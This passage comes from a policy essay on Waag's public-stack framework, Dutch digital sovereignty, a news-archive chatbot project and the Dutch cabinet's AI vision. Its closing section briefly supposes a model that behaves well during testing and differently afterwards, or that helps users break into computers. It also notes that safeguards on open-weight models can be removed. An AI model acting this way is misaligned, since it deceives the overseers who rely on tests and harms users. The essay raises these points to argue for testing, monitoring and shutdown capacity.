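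Most organisations that stay with big tech do so for practical reasons, and the hardest to counter is the need for an audience. Public broadcasters have to show that they reach people, and their funding partly depends on it. Waag advises publishing on one's own website first and then spreading the material through other channels, which Waag Futurelab's *social media* presents as a way to keep control of it. This protects the archive, but it doesn't bring the audience to the website, and the big platforms remain distributors. Mastodon's *why the social web must work together* (2026) acknowledges that no single open project can match the incumbents' money and marketing reach. Mastodon and Waag both back a joint effort, the European Social Stack.

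Bogaerts and colleagues suggest two changes that only governments can make. Funders could stop judging broadcasters mainly by the size of their audience, and lawmakers could require large platforms to exchange posts with smaller ones. The second would do more, because people could then leave Instagram without losing touch with those who stay.

Waag's allies acknowledge that usability is a problem. Bogaerts and colleagues found Mastodon and Matrix sound in design but said they needed to be easier to use, and they made the same complaint about Nextcloud, an alternative to commercial cloud storage. Waag's response is Public Nodes, which aims to make the fediverse as easy to use as the platforms people already know. Until that succeeds, switching will be hardest for the least confident users. At a Waag event in January 2026, speakers who help Amsterdam residents with digital problems put the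 share of residents who struggle with digital systems at 20 percent. The panel concluded that people should always be able to deal with a human being instead, which is sensible but increases costs.

Switching costs are easier to manage if an organisation is patient. Most organisations write off software within five years, so they can replace a tool when they would have had to buy a new one anyway. The Power Wash plan works on this principle. It suits visitor statistics better than social media, where organisations that leave mainly lose followers, and waiting doesn't reduce that loss.

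European procurement law requires public buyers to treat bidders equally, so a city can demand an open standard or the right to take its data elsewhere, but it generally cannot prefer a supplier just for being a non-profit. Small makers also struggle to offer the guarantees that a large company can. Bogaerts and colleagues add that governments are reluctant to open their systems to non-commercial developers, often citing security. Public buyers can get better terms by negotiating together. SIVON, a Dutch coalition of school boards, has obtained lower prices and stricter privacy terms from software companies this way. This is good evidence for collective bargaining, though the schools mostly got better behaviour from commercial suppliers.

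Funding is the weakest part of Waag's record. It had about 60 staff in 2024, according to Waag Futurelab (2024), and finances part of its work through European research programmes. Dutch ministries helped pay for the Power Wash and for Public Nodes. Such grants suit research projects that end, but a social network must stay online and have moderators on duty for as long as people use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, ran a fediverse pilot for the EU's own institutions. *Nodes on a Web (NOAW) unconference*, a 2026 announcement, refers to the pilot as closed.

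Stikker replies that too much is at stake to wait for big tech to accept society's rules. That is a reason to start, but it doesn't explain how to keep a service running, which was the Digital City's problem after a good start. Waag recognises this problem. Before its own funding ends in March 2027, Public Nodes is meant to deliver, among other things, business models that can sustain a service.

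## The six-part revision and its application to AI, 2025 to 2026

Waag was revising the public stack while broadcasters and cities were trying it out. In Waag Futurelab's *Research Agenda '25–'28*, Stikker and Sander van der Waal replace the four layers with six dimensions.

| Dimension | Central question | Waag's position |
|---|---|---|
| Power and representation | Who sits at the design table, and who is missing? | Civil-society organisations need a voice beside companies and governments |
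| Assumptions | What worldview do the makers hold, and how does it show in the design? | Most development pursues economic goals and neglects social ones |
| Ownership | How can ownership serve the common good? | A community can own technology |
| Governance | Which structures put the public interest first? | Communities can control digital commons together |
| Legislation and regulation | How can law contribute to a just society? | Human rights and competition policy are not negotiable |
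| Ecology | How can technology stay within the limits of the planet? | Companies and states should count environmental damage in their accounts |

The six dimensions cover questions such as who owns a technology, who decides about it and under which laws. None is a technical layer, and Waag now mentions hardware and software in its introduction. Ownership, previously implicit in the questions about funding, is now a separate dimension. Waag's suggestions for it include open-source licences and steward-ownership, in which control of a company stays with people bound to its mission and cannot be sold.

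Waag has also softened the 2018 contrast between market, state and commons. It now wants non-profit groups, private companies and public institutions to work together, and calls it a misconception that society must choose between government and business. This partly answers the objection that the three columns were too neat.

A drawback of the revision is that technical questions are harder to find. Encryption, for example, now fits only under legislation, where Waag mentions privacy by design. The questions have also changed. There are sixteen, compared with 37 entries in 2020, and legislation has a statement of intent instead of a question. A city buying software can answer "Who must account for this, and to whom?" for any product, but it can't do much with "How do we increase ownership that focuses on the common good?", which is a topic for a research programme. The revision also has no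 scoring.

### The Material Stack

Waag is developing a new bottom layer for the public stack, called the Material Stack, partly by experimenting with new materials in its own workshops. The layer covers raw materials, semi-finished products, working conditions and energy sources. Earlier versions of the public stack only touched on these subjects, and the Material Stack would give them their own analysis.

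This matters for AI because a language model needs a lot of hardware and electricity. A cooperative could run an open-source model on its own server and still depend on chips whose makers treat workers badly. Waag admits that completely green digital technology is utopian for now. It has not yet explained how clean a supply chain must be for a product to be acceptable.

### What Stikker says about AI

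Stikker and van der Waal write that problems with AI "arise primarily because of the interests of owner and developer". Large companies have the money to set the direction, and smaller firms, social organisations and individuals cannot invest on that scale, so the imbalance grows.

Stikker made similar points in public in 2025. On Dutch radio that June, she discussed a biography of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Waag Futurelab's *Marleen Stikker talks AI on NPO Radio 1* lists her concerns as disinformation, climate effects and the flow of money through the technology industry. By the following week, 44 chief executives had asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, by two years. In *By regulating AI we can prevent harm*, Stikker (2025) opposed the delay in a newspaper debate with one of them.

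Haaij (2025) interviewed Stikker together with Eppo van Nispen tot Sevenaer, director of the media archive Beeld & Geluid. One idea in their conversation is that people sort their experience into categories, data and code, and that AI output reflects this model of the world back to them. The model is a reduction of reality, and people should not confuse the two.

In 2026 Stikker has focused mostly on Europe's dependence on big tech in general. I4ADA's *Marleen Stikker* (2026) summarises a conversation in which she calls for open and sovereign infrastructure. Waag Futurelab's *Waag benoemt Sander van der Waal tot Strategy Director* reports that in September she called European digital sovereignty more important than ever. Waag wants its research to lead to policy and to parts of a public infrastructure for AI.

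The claim about owners' interests explains some problems well. A company that trains its model on journalism and then answers readers on its own page, so that they never visit the newspaper, is following its revenue model. The claim explains less well why language models make up sources, because a university's model can do this as easily as a company's.

### Searching a news archive

Waag is helping to build an AI system that readers can use to search the archives of De Correspondent and Follow the Money. According to Waag Futurelab's *Digital Autonomy that Fits*, the project runs from 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2028. The University of Amsterdam leads it, and the other research partner is the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. SIDN, which manages the .nl domain, funds it.

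Both publications rely on American companies for technology and compete with them for readers. In an interview published by D-ITP (2026), Hannes Cools, a communication scientist at the University of Amsterdam who works on the project, compares this dependence to being "hooked up to a digital drip". He wants the publications to move to European and open-source suppliers without having to do everything themselves.

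The researchers begin by asking the two newsrooms what digital autonomy means to them and mapping what they depend on and which alternatives exist. Focus groups follow with people of different ages and levels of experience with AI, including some who read neither publication. The newsrooms then build prototypes that let readers search the archive, have articles summarised or listen to stories as a podcast. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Digital Autonomy that fits* names GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, as one of the systems the partners will test. The partners have not decided whether the interface will be a chatbot.

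Waag is responsible for much of the design work with editors and readers. According to Waag Futurelab's *Veranderend nieuwsgebruik vraagt om technologie die past*, Waag will translate their needs and values into design principles and use these in a protocol for testing the models with both groups. The protocol will cover how well the technology works and whether it suits their values. Waag also wants to know which new dependencies an alternative creates. The project should produce a framework that other news organisations can use to choose technology, and guidelines for buying it. There are no results yet.

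The partners have not published an analysis along the six dimensions, so the following is an illustration. Suppose the interface becomes a chatbot. A reader asks a question, search software finds relevant articles, and a language model uses them to write an answer with links.

The project has made a good start on representation, since editors and readers take part before anyone has chosen a model. But it has not invited people who are mentioned in articles and belong to neither group. A man whose bankruptcy made the news ten years ago, for example, has an interest in how easily a chatbot can find that story.

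The plan assumes that readers want summaries, but some may prefer the full article or a better search box. A summary of a long investigation can also drop important qualifications, such as a company's denial. The point about reduction from Haaij's interview therefore applies to journalism too. The focus groups could test whether readers want summaries, provided the researchers would accept "no chatbot" as an answer.

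Ownership is divided. The publications control their archives, subject to the authors' rights, and can own the interface. The model's developer sets its licence, and somebody else may own the server. Under governance, the newsrooms would have to decide who can replace the model and who corrects a false answer about a living person. Readers have a say in the design, but nothing published so far gives them one after August 2028, which leaves them in a similar position to the residents of the Digital City.

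Readers' questions can be sensitive, which raises a problem under privacy law. An employee who is thinking of leaking documents, for example, might first search Follow the Money's archive for their employer's name. The model needs the text of the question to answer it, so end-to-end encryption can't hide that text from the server the way it can hide a video call. The newsroom would need a host it trusts and should avoid storing questions with anything that identifies the reader.

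For ecology, the partners could measure the electricity used per answer and compare a small model, a large model and ordinary search. Under the Material Stack, they would also ask where the chips came from.

### What can be public

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. With such a model, the publications could control much of their system.

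| Part | What the publications can control | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Its design and code, which they can publish | Readers' browsers and phones |
| Archive | Which articles the system can use | Authors' permission where they hold the rights |
| Hosting | The choice between their own server and a European provider | Chips, electricity and skilled staff |
| Open-weight model | The copy they run and when to replace it | The developer's training data, and its money for the next version |

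The last two rows are the most difficult. Two newsrooms cannot make chips or pay to train a large model from scratch, and even a country may struggle to do so. The Dutch government, citing the consultancy Ecorys, told parliament that a very large AI computing centre would need enormous investment. It is unclear to what extent Dutch organisations will soon develop models advanced enough to need one. The Dutch cabinet expects a smaller public supercomputer, part of the "AI factory" planned in Groningen, to open in late 2027 or early 2028. That would leave the archive project less than a year to use it.

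Open weights let the newsroom keep using its own copy of the model if the developer raises its prices or withdraws the model. Readers gain much less. Few people have the hardware to run a large model, and those who download the parameters still can't see what data the model was trained on or tell from the parameters why it gave a particular answer. Public weights also give readers no more say over a chatbot that runs on someone else's server.

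Waag replies partly with its definition of digital autonomy, which concerns what a news organisation can decide for itself. Open weights help a lot by that standard. But the public stack is meant to give citizens control, which is different from autonomy for an editor. To provide that control, the newsroom would have to give readers some formal power over the service, such as a seat on the body that chooses the model and handles complaints.

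### Are the alternatives good enough?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A newsroom that insists on a European model has to accept a bigger gap, so the demands for "open" and "European" can conflict.

How much this matters depends on the task. A model needs less ability to restate passages from supplied articles than to write complex software unaided. For the archive, a model from last year may be good enough. The partners could find out by asking it a hundred questions to which the editors know the answers, including some whose answers aren't in the archive, and counting the mistakes. Waag similarly warns that a newsroom can't judge whether a technology works by its origin.

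In June 2026 the Dutch benefits agency UWV stopped using Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, and continued a temporary trial of Microsoft's Copilot. The minister considered the trial secure enough (Monterie, 2026, *UWV kan door met Microsoft Copilot, na stopzetten Mistral*). The decision is a setback for European AI in government, but it doesn't by itself prove that Le Chat was worse. Central government also has its own chat tool, Vlam, which is intended as the sovereign alternative to commercial services and is expected to be widely released in the second half of the year (Monterie, 2026, *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren*).

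### Questioning government algorithms

Government ownership doesn't guarantee public values either, because a public body can use an algorithm against the people it serves. Two Waag projects, Algo-Lit and Algo-Resist, give citizens and civil servants tools for questioning the algorithms that public organisations use. Waag plans to strengthen citizens' position with a toolkit that explains their rights and what they can do.

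If a system selects someone for a benefits check, for instance, that person might want to know which data it used, whether an official reviewed the result and how to object. The official might need the same information to overrule the system. Waag's agenda gives no figures on whether the projects have changed any decisions. Waag had to cancel a workshop where residents could help make the municipality's algorithms more transparent. Explaining an algorithm helps people contest it, but they still need an authority that is obliged to respond.

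### The Dutch AI vision

On 6 November 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible for the digital economy, sent parliament the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), subtitled "choosing AI for everyone". Parts of it resemble Waag's views. According to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026), the cabinet wants to develop AI responsibly, have access to advanced technology without depending on a handful of foreign companies, and steer the transition by public values. It aims for "open strategic autonomy", meaning enough knowledge and capacity to make its own choices, without trying to make everything at home. In another letter, Aerdts argues that the country should have its own public AI infrastructure, partly to protect public values.

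The cabinet and Stikker also treat the AI Act as a basis, but they differ more on what AI is for. The cabinet has picked five sectors where it sees both economic opportunities and social needs: care, energy, food, security and high-tech industry. Stikker objected to this kind of reasoning during the Covid pandemic, saying in Ad Valvas' *Build your own mail server, it's really not rocket science* that AI should not be developed to serve "The Netherlands Inc".

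Citizens can give their views through an online platform in 2027 and 2028, after the cabinet has set its course. Waag wants people involved while the aims are still undecided. IO+ reports no plans for community ownership, and describes new institutions to finance growing technology companies.

The ZZD-coalitie, a civil-society group for careful and caring digitalisation, makes this its main complaint. It asks who will own the technology and who will merely be subject to it, and warns of "sovereignty-washing", which means using the promise of European independence to justify projects that concentrate power and profit in a few companies. The criticism is close to Waag's view that European ownership is not enough.

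Money is the other problem. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports only one amount in the vision, €120 million for a European AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, called the plan "a toothless tiger". A small budget is just as much a problem for Stikker's proposals, because community ownership would also need funding.

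### Can the framework find a dangerous model?

Nothing in the six dimensions requires anyone to test what a model does. They would therefore produce the same analysis for two archive chatbots with the same owner, licence, board and electricity bill, even if one answered correctly and the other invented a criminal accusation about a living person once in every thousand answers.

The problem gets worse with more capable systems. A model might help a user break into computers, or behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it line by line, and they can't fully predict it. A cooperative with excellent values could therefore produce a model that does things none of its members wanted. To detect and stop this, the cooperative would need testers who try to make the model misbehave, monitoring while it is in use, and a way to switch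 it off.

When the interviewer in HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023) asked Stikker whether AI might soon lead a life of its own, she answered "nonsense". But a system doesn't need a life of its own to take harmful steps that its owner never intended. Dutch politicians now ask about more advanced AI as a practical matter. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, Aerdts (2026) answered a parliamentary committee that had asked at what point the government would stop further development, and what it would do if AI became smarter than people.

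Waag could reply that owners decide how long to test a model, whether outsiders may examine it and whether to release it despite a bad result. A company in a hurry will test less carefully, and that is a matter of interests and governance. This is true, but it only explains why an owner might ignore a danger and doesn't help a careful owner discover one. Waag could partly fix this by adding questions to the governance dimension about which tests the model has passed, who carried them out and who can stop the model.

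Some of Waag's other work deals more directly with how models behave. Waag Futurelab's *Current projects* describes a study in which Waag, the research organisation TNO and civil-society groups try out a method for identifying values and building them into GPT-NL. Waag has also investigated how chatbots affect the well-being of young parents. Choosing values with the public is useful, but someone must still check that the trained model follows them, even when a user tries to persuade it not to.

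Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking the developer's permission. But users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies if someone finds a serious fault.

The cabinet is considering a Dutch AI safety institute like Britain's AI Security Institute and expects advice on it in December 2026. Such an institute could do the testing that Waag's framework lacks. It would then face Waag's questions about who pays for it, who chooses what it tests, and whether it can keep a model off the market.
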